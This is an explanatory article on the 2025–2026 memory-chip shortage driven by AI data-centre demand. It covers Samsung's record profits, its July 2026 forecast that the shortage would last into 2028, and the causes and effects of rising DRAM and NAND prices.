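# Samsung's 2026 warning that memory shortages will last into 2028, and its record profits

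## Memory chips, their three main makers and the swings of the market

On 30 July 2026 Samsung Electronics, the South Korean company that is the world's largest seller of computer memory, said that the worldwide shortage of memory chips would get worse in 2027 and continue in 2028. It also reported a record quarterly profit that day. Both the shortage and the record profit arose because companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) were ordering more memory than the industry's factories could make, and paying several times the old price for it.

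### DRAM, HBM and NAND

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the fast working memory of computers, phones and servers. Shops sell it as RAM, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its data without power. It is far slower than DRAM but much cheaper for the same capacity, so it serves as storage in phones and in computers' solid-state drives (SSDs). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of eight, twelve or sixteen DRAM chips stacked on top of one another. The stack sits right beside an AI processor and connects to it through a thousand or more wires. HBM4, the generation that went into volume production in 2026, has about two thousand.

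The industry calls DRAM other than HBM conventional, or ordinary, DRAM. Most of it is DDR5, which goes into modules for PCs and servers, or LPDDR5, a low-power version used in phones and, more recently, servers.

In phones and PCs, flash holds the operating system, apps and photos. When the user opens something, the device copies it into DRAM for the processor to use. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm, projected an average of 8.5 gigabytes (GB) of DRAM per smartphone for the year, with about 12 GB in expensive models, 8 GB in mid-range ones and 4 GB in the cheapest. IDC (2026), another research firm, expected that a phone that might have had 12 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of flash storage a year earlier could now have 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price.

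An AI server also needs HBM, for its speed. Ma and Patterson, two Google engineers, published rough figures for the different kinds of memory in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). Dividing capacity by speed gives the last column here, the time it takes to read everything in the device once.

| Device | Capacity | Data read per second | Time to read it all |
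|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB | 0.03 seconds |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB | 1.3 seconds |
| One LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB | 0.3 seconds |
| One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB | 17 minutes |

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor reads the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers fixed in training, and the KV cache, which is a record of the conversation so far. It then adds an entry to the cache and starts again. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes processors that spend more of this time waiting for memory than calculating. Operators can reduce the problem by serving many users at once, because one reading of the weights then serves all of them. But each user needs a separate KV cache, so serving more users at once takes up more memory capacity.

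Processors have also improved faster than memory. Between 2012 and 2022, by Ma and Patterson's figures, the calculating speed of Nvidia's AI processors rose 80-fold on one standard measure, while the speed of their memory rose 17-fold. Meanwhile, AI models came to need more memory because they accept longer documents and because "reasoning" models write thousands of tokens of working before answering.

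HBM is the smaller part of an AI server's memory. NVIDIA's 2026 system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a full rack with 72 AI processors and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). It contains 20.7 terabytes (TB, a thousand gigabytes) of HBM4 and 54 TB of LPDDR5X. That is 50% more HBM than the previous generation had and two and a half times as much LPDDR, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The LPDDR belongs to the CPUs, which schedule the work, keep track of each user's context and route KV cache data, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* explains. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model again and again, give the CPUs more of this work. According to TechInsights' *System Memory is No Longer an Afterthought in AI Server Design* (2026), ordinary DRAM was once a secondary matter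 in the design of AI servers but is now a main constraint.

NAND provides bulk storage for training data, copies of the models, and the documents that a model looks up while answering. The drives hold far more than household ones. In December 2025, several large cloud companies were testing SSDs of 122 and 245 TB, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

### Samsung, SK hynix and Micron

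Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports TrendForce's figures for July to September 2026. Worldwide DRAM revenue was $192.6 billion in those three months. Samsung took 37.8% of it, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, which left about 13% for all other makers.

Counterpoint Research, a competing firm, reports nearly the same shares and also lists CXMT, the largest Chinese maker. The figures up to the second quarter of 2026 come from Counterpoint's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, and the third-quarter figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

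| Share of DRAM revenue | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 33% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| SK hynix | 39% | 33% | 32% | 29% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron | 22% | 26% | 22% | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | 4% | 5% | 8% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

SK hynix's market share by revenue fell from 39% to 25% in a year, although it had led in HBM, the product widely associated with AI. The price of ordinary DRAM was rising faster than that of HBM. According to TrendForce, cited in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), HBM made up a larger part of SK hynix's shipments than of its rivals', which held back its average price. HBM makers tend to settle prices well ahead. Micron, for example, had agreed price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply by December 2025, before the steepest rises in ordinary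 DRAM.

Samsung also leads in NAND. It had 28% of NAND revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and SK hynix had 19%, according to Counterpoint data reported in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (권, 2026).

### Why making HBM reduces the supply of ordinary DRAM

Memory makers build their chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 30 centimetres across, which go through hundreds of processing steps before a machine cuts them into individual chips, or dies. A chip factory (a fab) has a fixed amount of cleanroom, the dust-free space where the machines stand, and can process only so many wafers a month. Customers buy memory by capacity, so the industry measures production as bit output, the total number of bits of memory it makes. Makers can raise bit output by processing more wafers or by getting more working bits from each. Switching to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) lowers the number of bits per wafer.

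HBM chips are larger than ordinary memory chips of the same capacity. Every chip in a stack except the top one has to pass power and signals to the chips above it through vertical metal-filled holes called through-silicon vias, which take up area. Patel and colleagues compare two SK hynix products, an ordinary DDR4 chip that fits 0.296 gigabits into a square millimetre and an HBM3 chip that fits 0.16. The HBM3 chip therefore needs 1.85 times as much silicon for the same number of bits, not counting losses in manufacturing.

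Stacking the dies then compounds small failure rates. A 12-high stack has twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die that handles communication with the processor, so the maker has to complete twelve bonds. In the simplest case, one bad bond ruins the whole stack, including the good dies. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, an eight-high stack comes out right 0.99⁸ of the time, or about 92%, and a 12-high stack 0.99¹² of the time, or about 89%. (The formula is from Patel and colleagues, who print 87% for the second case, apparently by mistake.) Real stacks do somewhat worse because slight misalignments that are harmless in a few layers add up over many.

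Patel and colleagues think makers lose even more at an earlier stage, on the wafer, where getting enough power up through the vias is difficult. In August 2025 they judged that all three companies had much lower yields (the share of chips that work) on HBM than on ordinary memory, and that Samsung's HBM yields were the lowest.

Together, the larger die and the 89% stacking yield mean that HBM needs about 2.1 times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory (1.85 ÷ 0.89). Makers usually quote three times. To reach that figure, an HBM wafer would also have to produce around 30% fewer good dies than an ordinary wafer, beyond the loss from die size. That seems plausible, but the companies keep their yields secret, and the die-size comparison uses older products.

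The estimate that a bit of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three bits of DDR5 comes mostly from Micron. The company told investors in December 2025 that HBM had a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5" and that the ratio rises with each generation. At a chip conference in August 2026, it again said that HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, takes about three times as much silicon as DDR5, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). S&P Global (2026) cites a Micron executive for "more than three times". *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026), an engineering paper on cheaper memory modules, also uses a ratio of approximately three. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if all these sources were independent, though die sizes and yields also support the estimate.

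If a wafer of ordinary DRAM gives 3 TB of good memory, a round number used for illustration, then moving 100 wafers to HBM replaces 300 TB of ordinary DRAM with 100 TB of HBM. The world's memory output falls by 200 TB, although the fab is just as busy. The 100 TB of HBM is enough for not quite five of Nvidia's racks, while the lost 300 TB of DRAM would have gone into about 35,000 average smartphones.

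A rack takes even more than that, because it also contains 54 TB of LPDDR5X, the type of memory used in phones. Its 20.7 TB of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as about 62 TB of ordinary DRAM. Together, the two are equivalent to 116 TB of ordinary DRAM, or the memory of about 13,700 phones.

The shortage of ordinary DRAM comes partly from the conversion of wafers to HBM and partly from AI servers, which also use ordinary DRAM directly. This second effect was clear by the third quarter of 2026. According to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网, HBM revenue had nearly doubled in a year, but its share of all DRAM revenue had fallen because revenue from DDR had grown by 500% and from LPDDR by almost 400%. Most of that growth came from higher prices, so it can't be used to work out each type's share of the bits. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* cites a projection that AI-related DRAM of all kinds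 would take about 20% of the world's wafer output in 2026.

### Contract prices, spot prices and small gaps

Most memory sells at a contract price, which large buyers, such as cloud companies and the makers of PCs and phones, negotiate with the memory makers, typically every month or quarter. Smaller lots for immediate delivery sell at the spot price, which changes daily. The spot market is small and quick to react, so its prices usually change direction first, and both sides then use the latest spot price in the next contract negotiation. Since late 2025, a growing number of buyers have also signed binding contracts for several years of supply. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* suggests that these contracts may make the market's swings less severe.

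The market has swung sharply because neither buyers nor chipmakers can adjust quickly. Servers can't run without memory, and it has no substitute, so a company that has already paid for the processors will pay a very high price for DRAM. Phone makers can use less memory only by redesigning their phones or selling fewer of them. Fabs normally run close to full capacity, and a new one takes years to build.

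A hypothetical example shows how a gap between supply and demand that would hardly matter in many industries can move memory prices by about half. If buyers purchase 1% less for each 10% rise in price, and supply falls 5% short of what they want at today's price, it takes five successive rises of 10% to remove the excess demand. Those rises compound to 61%. With a 5% surplus, it takes five successive cuts of 10%, which leave the price about 41% lower.

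In the last three months of 2025, Samsung shipped only a few per cent more bits of DRAM than in the quarter before, but at an average price about 40% higher, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. The article reports that cloud companies accepted higher prices because they cared most about securing supply, and everyone else had to match them to keep their allocation, the amount of future output that a maker assigns to each customer.

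The third quarter of 2026 was milder for NAND but showed the same imbalance. 권 reports that revenue rose 23%, on 6% more bits and a price per bit about 16% higher. For DRAM, 凤凰网 reports that bits shipped grew about 4%, in a quarter when revenue was nearly five times that of a year earlier. The average DRAM price had reached $1.90 per gigabit, or roughly $15 per gigabyte. At that average, which includes expensive HBM, the 8 GB in a mid-range phone would cost its maker about $120.

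### The glut of 2022–2023

The same arithmetic had hurt memory makers only three years earlier. During the pandemic, people bought PCs to work and study at home, cloud companies expanded, and memory makers added capacity. In 2022, inflation and rising interest rates cut into sales of PCs and phones. Device makers had months' worth of memory in their warehouses and used that up before ordering more, so memory orders fell much further than device sales.

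Memory makers did not cut output as soon as prices fell. Most of a fab's cost is in buildings and machines that the owner has already paid for, so producing at a loss can lose less money than stopping. SK hynix and Micron announced cutbacks in late 2022, while Samsung held out until April 2023 before announcing its own. Prices kept falling for months after that.

Memory is by far the largest business of Samsung's chip division, Device Solutions (DS), which also designs chips and manufactures them for other companies. The division made an operating profit (revenue minus running costs, before interest and tax) of 23.8 trillion won in 2022. In 2023 it lost money in every quarter, for a total operating loss of 14.9 trillion won, roughly $11 billion.

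A company that has been through this has good reason to hesitate over a new fab. It has to commit the money during a boom, when prices make every project look profitable, and the first chips may arrive in the next slump. The new fab can even cause the slump. Under the invented numbers used earlier, if a maker with 38% of a balanced market expands alone and adds 5% to the world's supply, its output rises by 13%. The price of all its chips, not just the extra ones, falls by 41%, so its revenue drops by a third. Samsung is too large to ignore this effect, as a small producer could. If demand is growing rapidly, the extra 5% fills a gap instead of creating a surplus, but only if the demand is still there when the fab opens.

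Some of this caution remained in December 2025, when the shortage was already well under way. Micron told investors it could not meet demand in any part of its market and that industry supply would remain "substantially short of the demand for the foreseeable future". It raised its planned investment for the financial year by 11%, from $18 billion to about $20 billion, and promised to stay "disciplined" about spending. Its experience in 2023 was probably only one reason for the modest increase. Micron was also short of cleanroom space and said the wait for new space was getting longer around the world, so a bigger budget could not have bought many more wafers in 2026.

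## From weak profits in mid-2025 to a shortage in early 2026

A year before its record results, Samsung reported one of its weakest quarters since the losses of 2023. From April to June 2025 it made an operating profit of 4.7 trillion won, less than half its profit in the same quarter of 2024. The chip division earned only 0.4 trillion won on revenue of 27.9 trillion, according to the company's announcement, reprinted by LEDinside as *Samsung Electronics Announces Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025).

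An accounting charge explains part of the weak profit. Samsung lowered the book value of its unsold memory chips, and a company has to count such a reduction as a loss immediately, even before it sells the chips. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Posts Q2 Operating Profit of 4.6 Trillion Won*, which gives the preliminary figure, describes this as a cautious step ahead of an expected recovery later in the year. Such a charge also helps later profits, because a chip with a lower book value brings in more profit when it sells.

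Samsung had other troubles that its rivals mostly did not share. Its HBM took longer than expected to pass quality tests at Nvidia, its main HBM customer. Its contract manufacturing business wrote down inventory because of US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, and its older production lines were underused. US tariffs hurt its appliance business.

The memory market, meanwhile, was already recovering. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 17% in the same quarter and most contract prices were going up again, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%*. SK hynix's DRAM revenue grew 26%.

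### How prices outran the forecasts

In the summer of 2025, DDR4, the generation before DDR5, had the steepest price increases. TrendForce expected contract prices for DDR4 in consumer devices to rise 40–45% in the third quarter, against 10–15% for ordinary DRAM overall, according to I-Connect007's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends*. The big makers were moving production to newer types, so this could easily have been the usual scarcity of an outgoing product. On 10 September, TrendForce still expected prices to fall in the first half of 2026, though by less than it had previously forecast, according to its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025).

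TrendForce first forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise by 8–13% in the last quarter of 2025. On 29 October, in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), it raised the forecast to 18–23% and warned that it would probably have to raise it again. In February 2026, TrendForce reported that the actual increase was 45–50%.

TrendForce also raised its forecast for the next quarter. In early January 2026, it expected prices to rise 55–60%. On 2 February, *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) put the rise at 90–95%, with the price of DRAM for PCs more than doubling in three months. The final figure was slightly higher, at 93–98%, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026).

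Cloud companies had begun to spend a larger share of their AI budgets on running models for users rather than training them. This required general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, so their orders spread from HBM and the largest memory modules to modules of nearly every size. Memory makers' inventories had also run down, and TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) described them as almost depleted by late November. After that, the makers could sell little more than they produced. Fourth-quarter PC sales then beat expectations, and even large PC makers with an agreed allocation saw their own stocks shrink.

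NAND prices followed. In its February outlook, TrendForce expected NAND contract prices to rise 55–60% in the first quarter, partly because makers were switching some NAND production lines to DRAM, which was more profitable. Some buyers of SSDs for data centres were also stockpiling. Stockpiling makes a shortage worse, and when buyers stop, orders drop, as they did in 2022.

TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast that contract prices would rise another 58–63% for ordinary DRAM and 70–75% for NAND in the second quarter of 2026. This time the firm left its DRAM forecast unchanged two months later. If the firm was right, ordinary DRAM that cost $100 in the third quarter of 2025 cost $280–297 in the first quarter of 2026 and $442–484 in the second.

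Phone makers also faced steep price increases. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that the price of LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, would rise by at least 70–75% in the second quarter. Samsung seemed to be asking for the whole increase at once, while SK hynix first quoted smaller increases, which suggested that it would raise prices in steps.

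### Where Samsung's profit came from

The table sets Samsung's results, in trillions of won, beside the change in the contract price of ordinary DRAM from the quarter before.

| Quarter | Samsung's operating profit | Chip division's operating profit | Chip division's revenue | Contract price of ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 27.9 | Rising for most products |
| Q3 2025 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 33.1 | +10–15% (forecast) |
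| Q4 2025 | 20.1 | 16.4 | 44.0 | +45–50% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.2 | 53.7 | 81.7 | +93–98% |

Prices only partly explained the third-quarter recovery. Samsung (2025) also credited a sharp fall in one-off costs such as write-downs, and reported that it was now selling HBM3E to "all related customers", which presumably included Nvidia. In the fourth quarter, the company's operating profit beat its quarterly record of 17.6 trillion won, set in 2018, as The Star noted in *Samsung expects Q4 operating profit to triple to record high*. Samsung (2026) attributed the memory business's share of the profit to sales of HBM and other expensive products, and to the "overall market price surge".

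In the first quarter of 2026, Samsung nearly tripled the new record (Samsung, 2026). The chip division earned about 49 times the 1.1 trillion won it had made a year earlier and contributed 94% of the whole company's profit, according to Daily Sabah's *Samsung chip income soars nearly 50-fold for record quarterly profit* (2026). The multiple is so large mainly because early 2025 was so poor. Chip profit rose a little more than threefold from the previous quarter, which is still a very large increase for a business of this size.

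Between the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the chip division's revenue rose by 53.8 trillion won and its operating profit by 53.3 trillion. Almost all the extra revenue became profit. A memory chip costs about the same to make whatever it sells for, so a price rise goes nearly straight to the maker. (The comparison exaggerates this somewhat, because the write-downs had pushed the 2025 figure down.)

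Samsung's first-quarter profit also excluded staff bonuses, which the company was still negotiating. In the second quarter, it set aside about 10.5% of the half-year's operating profit for a special bonus, according to Samsung's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At that rate, the first quarter's share would be about 6 trillion won, and the quarter's profit would still have been a record after deducting it.

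Most of Samsung's memory revenue for the quarter came from ordinary memory that AI demand had made scarce. Rupani (2026), in *Samsung postQ snapshot*, puts the total at 74.8 trillion won, with 52.1 trillion from DRAM and 22.7 trillion from NAND. HBM accounted for only 3.3 trillion, or about 6% of the DRAM figure, and fell short of analysts' expectations.

On 30 April Samsung confirmed that ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM. Im reported in *Samsung Electronics* (2026) that this was because HBM makers usually agree prices for a year at a time, while ordinary DRAM prices had risen at each quarterly negotiation. TrendForce found that HBM contract prices had fallen in 2026. Samsung could therefore have earned more in the short run by making less HBM, but it chose to keep a balance between the two. It expected the difference in profitability to narrow considerably in 2027, after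 HBM buyers had negotiated new prices while all types of memory were scarce.

The memory shortage hurt Samsung's other businesses. Its mobile and network business, which has to buy memory for every phone, made 2.8 trillion won in the first quarter, 35% less than a year earlier. Profit from displays fell 20%, Daily Sabah reported.

### Forecasts of the shortage's length, December 2025 to March 2026

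Micron gave an early sign that it expected the shortage to last. On 3 December 2025, Micron (2025) announced that it would give up Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer brand for memory and SSDs, and stop shipping the products at the end of February 2026. It wanted the supply for "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". If Micron had expected only a six-month shortage, it would probably have rationed Crucial products and kept the brand. But it may have preferred data-centre customers anyway, so the decision is only indirect evidence of how long it thought the shortage would last.

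Two weeks later, Micron told investors that supply would stay tight "through and beyond calendar 2026", but named no end date. The first of its new fabs, in Idaho, would produce its first wafers in mid-2027, a little sooner than planned. A second Idaho fab would be operational by the end of 2028, and one in New York would provide supply in 2030 and beyond. Micron also expected the industry to ship about 20% more bits of both DRAM and NAND in 2026 than in 2025. Output was growing quickly, but not as quickly as orders. Because cleanroom space was short, most of the growth in output would have to come from newer manufacturing processes.

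Christopher Moore, a marketing vice president at Micron, was more definite in an interview around January 2026. He said the first Idaho fab, begun three years earlier, would come online in mid-2027. Micron would then have to get all the equipment running and wait for customers to test and approve the chips, so "meaningful output" would not arrive until 2028. Tom's Guide's *'There's just not enough supply to go around'* also attributes to Micron the view that the shortage might last "until the AI demand starts to fade away", but that passage refers to memory manufacturers in the third person and may well be the interviewer's comment. The same article cites the chief executive of the British retailer Scan Computers, who disagreed and thought the shortage was "just another market cycle".

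By March, Micron was attributing its results partly to "structural supply constraints" and forecasting more revenue for a single quarter than it had made in any full year through fiscal 2024.

The longest forecast came from Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK hynix. He spoke to reporters at an Nvidia conference in California on 16 March 2026. *SK chairman warns global memory shortage may last through 2030* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he expects the industry's supply to remain more than 20% short through 2030. *SK Group chairman says wafer shortage to last until 2030* (Yang, Cherney and colleagues, Reuters, 2026) quotes the same remark as saying that the shortage "could continue until 2030", which makes 2030 a possibility rather than a firm prediction. The Reuters version is probably closer to what he said, because it reads like verbatim speech, hesitations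 included.

Chey argued that HBM uses a great many wafers and that the industry needs at least four to five years to add more. Micron's first Idaho fab fits this estimate well, at about five years from the start of work to volume production. But a wait of four to five years from March 2026 applies only to fabs that companies began planning then. Others were already under construction and would open well before 2030. To predict a shortage lasting until 2030, Chey also had to assume that demand would outgrow those fabs, which is much less certain than how long a fab takes to build.

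The 20% figure is also hard to interpret because Chey did not say at what price demand would exceed supply by that much. At a high enough price, some buyers drop out and the gap closes, as was already starting to happen with cheap phones. Chey was also speaking for a seller, which benefits if customers expect scarcity until 2030, because they will pay more now and sign longer contracts. But he did promise to try to steady DRAM prices, and he warned that concentrating too much on HBM could leave phone and PC makers without enough ordinary memory.

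### Samsung's warning of 30 April 2026

On the day Samsung published its first-quarter results, Kim Jaejune, an executive vice president in its memory business, told analysts that supply fell "far short of customer demand". According to Cyprus Mail's *Samsung reports record profit as chip income jumps 49-fold on AI boom* (2026), he added that the gap would be wider in 2027 than in 2026, based on the demand Samsung had already received for 2027. Samsung was increasing its investment sharply, but factories take time to build, as Kim pointed out, so spending in 2026 could add little to supply in 2027.

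Kim based this on customers' requests, which makes it better evidence than a general view of where AI is going. With eight months left before 2027, more orders were likely to follow, and the gap might turn out larger than he described. But customers were ordering early because they feared a shortage, as Kim explained in The Investor's *HBM revenue seen growing more than threefold in 2026* (2026), and that fear also gives them a reason to order too much. If a buyer needs 100 units and expects to receive two-thirds of whatever it asks for, it will ask for 150. When the maker delivers 100, it sees a shortage of 50 units, even though the buyer has everything it needs.

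Binding contracts reduce this problem, because a buyer that must pay for what it orders has less reason to exaggerate. On the same call, Samsung said it had signed its first binding multi-year supply contracts. It named no customers and gave no terms, so outsiders could not tell how much of the 2027 demand was firm.

Kim also did not say in April when the shortage would end. He compared 2027 with 2026 and said he expected supply to remain constrained for the time being. Campbell, in *Samsung expects the memory crisis to get worse in 2027*, wrote that the shortage might last until at least 2028, but he inferred this from when new fabs were expected to open. Samsung itself did not extend its forecast to 2028 until July, when Kim also said that it takes more than three years from starting a new fab to producing wafers in it.

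## Samsung's results for April to June 2026

On 30 July 2026, Samsung (2026) reported revenue of 171.5 trillion won and an operating profit of 89.5 trillion for the second quarter, both records. The chip division (DS) earned 89.2 trillion of the profit, or 99.7%, on revenue of 127.5 trillion. The company's operating profit was about $62 billion, which Money Today's *Samsung Electronics Earns 89.2 Trillion Won from Semiconductors Alone in Second Quarter* (2026) compares with the $53.5 billion that Nvidia made from February to April. Samsung's operating profit for the whole of 2025 was 43.6 trillion won, less than half of this quarter's.

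| Business | Revenue (trillion won) | Operating profit (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (DS) | 127.5 | 89.2 |
| Phones and network equipment | 33.2 | −0.7 |
| Televisions and appliances | 14.5 | Slight loss |
| Displays | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Whole company | 171.5 | 89.5 |

The table leaves out Harman, a subsidiary that makes car electronics and audio equipment. Even so, the four businesses' revenues add up to 11 trillion won more than the company's total, because the businesses sell parts to one another and the total excludes those sales.

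Samsung had already published a profit estimate of 89.4 trillion won on 7 July, above the 87.3 trillion that analysts expected, according to FBC News' *Samsung posts record Q2 profit on AI chip demand despite share fall* (2026). That article converts the estimate to $58.4 billion. The later figure of $62 billion is higher almost entirely because the won gained about 6% against the dollar in between. On 30 July, Samsung first reported how each division had done and what its managers expected next.

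### Growth of 19-fold and 250-fold

Samsung's profit was 19 times the 4.68 trillion won it had made a year earlier. For the chip division, Jin and Lee (2026), reporting for Reuters, give a rise of more than 250-fold, while Katanich (2026), in *Samsung profit jumps 1,814% as South Korean tech giants benefit*, calculates 223-fold. The figures differ because Samsung rounded the division's year-earlier profit to 0.4 trillion won, which could mean anything from 0.35 to 0.45 trillion, so the multiple could be anywhere from 198 to 255. Reuters probably had a more exact figure, close to 0.35 trillion.

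Both year-on-year multiples are large mostly because Samsung did so badly in the spring of 2025. The chip division's revenue grew 4.6-fold over the same year. Its profit was about 13 times the 7.0 trillion won it made in the third quarter of 2025, and 66% higher than in the first quarter of 2026. The comparison with the first quarter is the most useful for judging what happened during the spring.

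### Price and volume

Samsung publishes only rounded changes in its memory prices and shipments. Kim Jaejune, the memory executive who had warned in April of a wider gap, gave these figures on the results call, according to a transcript by the investor website Stock Alarm (2026). Average selling prices rose from the first quarter by a mid-40s percentage for DRAM and a high-60s percentage for NAND. Shipments, counted in bits, rose by a low-teens percentage for DRAM and a low single-digit percentage for NAND.

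If DRAM prices rose 45% and shipments 12%, DRAM revenue rose 62% (1.45 × 1.12 = 1.62). If NAND prices rose 68% and shipments 2%, NAND revenue rose 71%. Samsung's memory revenue, which was 52.1 trillion won from DRAM and 22.7 trillion from NAND in the first quarter, would then have grown by about 49 trillion. The extra shipments would have added only about 7 trillion at first-quarter prices. The remaining 42 trillion depended on higher prices.

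This estimate is slightly too high. It puts memory revenue at about 123 trillion won, which leaves only 4 trillion of the division's 127.5 trillion for chip design and contract manufacturing. Those two businesses brought in about 7 trillion in the first quarter. The real increases were probably near the lower end of Kim Jaejune's ranges, but this hardly changes the balance between price and volume.

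Samsung shipped a record number of bits of both kinds of memory, and more DRAM than it had forecast. Some of the extra DRAM may have come from inventory. Kim Jaejune described inventories as very low and expected DRAM shipments to grow by only a mid-single-digit percentage in the third quarter.

Samsung's average DRAM price rose less than the 58–63% that TrendForce had forecast for contract prices of ordinary DRAM. Samsung's average includes HBM, which mostly sells at yearly prices. Im, writing for Morningstar before the full results, suggested that multi-year contracts, which limit how far prices can move, were also holding prices down. Im had expected Samsung's DRAM prices to rise 40% but cut the estimate to 30% after seeing the preliminary revenue.

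Samsung's own figure was higher than both. The estimate may have been too low, or Samsung may have raised its average price partly by selling more of its expensive server memory, which increases the average even if no single product costs more. Money Today also reports that Samsung raised DRAM contract prices by about 30%, which fits the second explanation. Either way, prices were rising more slowly than in the first quarter, when contract prices of ordinary DRAM nearly doubled.

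### How much of the added revenue became profit

The chip division's revenue rose by 45.8 trillion won from the first quarter, and its operating profit rose by 35.5 trillion won, or 78% of the added revenue. That share is very high by the standards of most industries, but lower than in the previous three quarters, when the division kept almost all of its added revenue as profit.

Its costs had risen by 10.3 trillion won, or 37%. Making and shipping a little more memory could explain only part of the increase, and most of it probably came from staff bonuses. The Standard's *Samsung flags 19 fold jump in profit but shares slump* reports that Samsung agreed in May to link its chip workers' pay to operating profit. Second-quarter costs had to include the bonus for the whole half-year, roughly 15 trillion won at 10.5% of operating profit.

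Not all of the bonus reduced the second quarter's profit. Under accounting rules, factory workers' pay is part of the cost of the chips they make, and Samsung counts that cost as an expense only when it sells the chips. Until then, the bonus share for unfinished and unsold chips stays in the value of the inventory. Some of the bonus for the first half will therefore reduce profits later in the year.

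Samsung did not say how much it had charged so far. The Standard cites analysts who thought that without the bonuses, the company's profit would probably have passed 100 trillion won, which implies a charge of at least 10.6 trillion. That is about as much as the whole increase in the chip division's costs. If the analysts were right, then before bonuses nearly every extra won of chip revenue again became profit, as it had in the winter. (Research spending across the company also rose, from 11 trillion won to 16 trillion, but this may include some of the same bonuses.)

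Samsung estimated that a stronger dollar also added about 3.1 trillion won to operating profit compared with the first quarter, mainly in its component businesses. This was about a tenth of the increase in the company's profit and was unrelated to the shortage.

Samsung's free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, was 91.0 trillion won, according to Kyal (2026), writing for the data firm Visible Alpha. That is more than its operating profit and two-thirds more than analysts expected. Part of it was probably money that customers had paid in advance under multi-year contracts. Samsung's chief financial officer said on the call that such payments could affect the figure.

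### Losses on phones, televisions and appliances

Samsung's mobile and network business lost 0.7 trillion won, after a profit of 2.8 trillion in the first quarter. It was the business's first quarterly loss, Jin and Lee report, and it came even though the Galaxy S26 phones sold well and revenue was higher than a year earlier. Daniel Araujo, an executive in the mobile business, blamed the price of memory and expected the pressure to last through the second half of the year.

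Televisions and appliances also made a slight loss, although a major sporting event lifted television sales. Together with phones and network equipment, they make up the Device eXperience (DX) division, which lost about 0.8 trillion won on revenue of 48 trillion. Money Today's machine-translated article gives the division's loss as 80 billion won, which can't be right because the mobile and network business alone lost 700 billion.

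The division's loss was less than 1% of what the chip division earned, and it overstates the harm to Samsung as a whole. When the phone business buys memory from the chip division, a higher price moves profit from one part of the company to another and leaves the total unchanged. Samsung loses only on memory it buys from other makers, or when higher prices deter people from buying its phones and televisions.

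Phone makers without a memory business have no such compensation. Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) estimates that smartphone memory cost over 80% more in the second quarter than in the first. Prices had already risen in the first quarter, by over 50% for phone DRAM and over 90% for phone NAND, according to Counterpoint's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026). By these estimates, phone memory cost roughly three times as much in the second quarter as at the end of 2025.

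Counterpoint also compared the cost of all the components in phones of 2026 with that of similar models launched a year earlier.

| Type of phone | Rise in component cost over a year | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-end | 70% | Almost all of the rise came from memory; makers sharply cut orders for these phones |
| Mid-range | 52% | Memory was 40% of the total; fewer phones had the better processors and cameras |
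| Premium | Nearly 50% | DRAM became the most expensive single component, ahead of the processor |

If the parts for a mid-range phone cost $200 in 2025, for example, those for its 2026 equivalent would cost $304, including about $122 for memory. The maker can charge more, use cheaper parts elsewhere in the phone or accept a smaller profit. Samsung was trying to sell more of its expensive phones, whose buyers tolerate price rises more easily. Counterpoint expected the components for the largest version of Apple's next top model, with a terabyte of storage, to cost nearly $300 more than those for the previous model.

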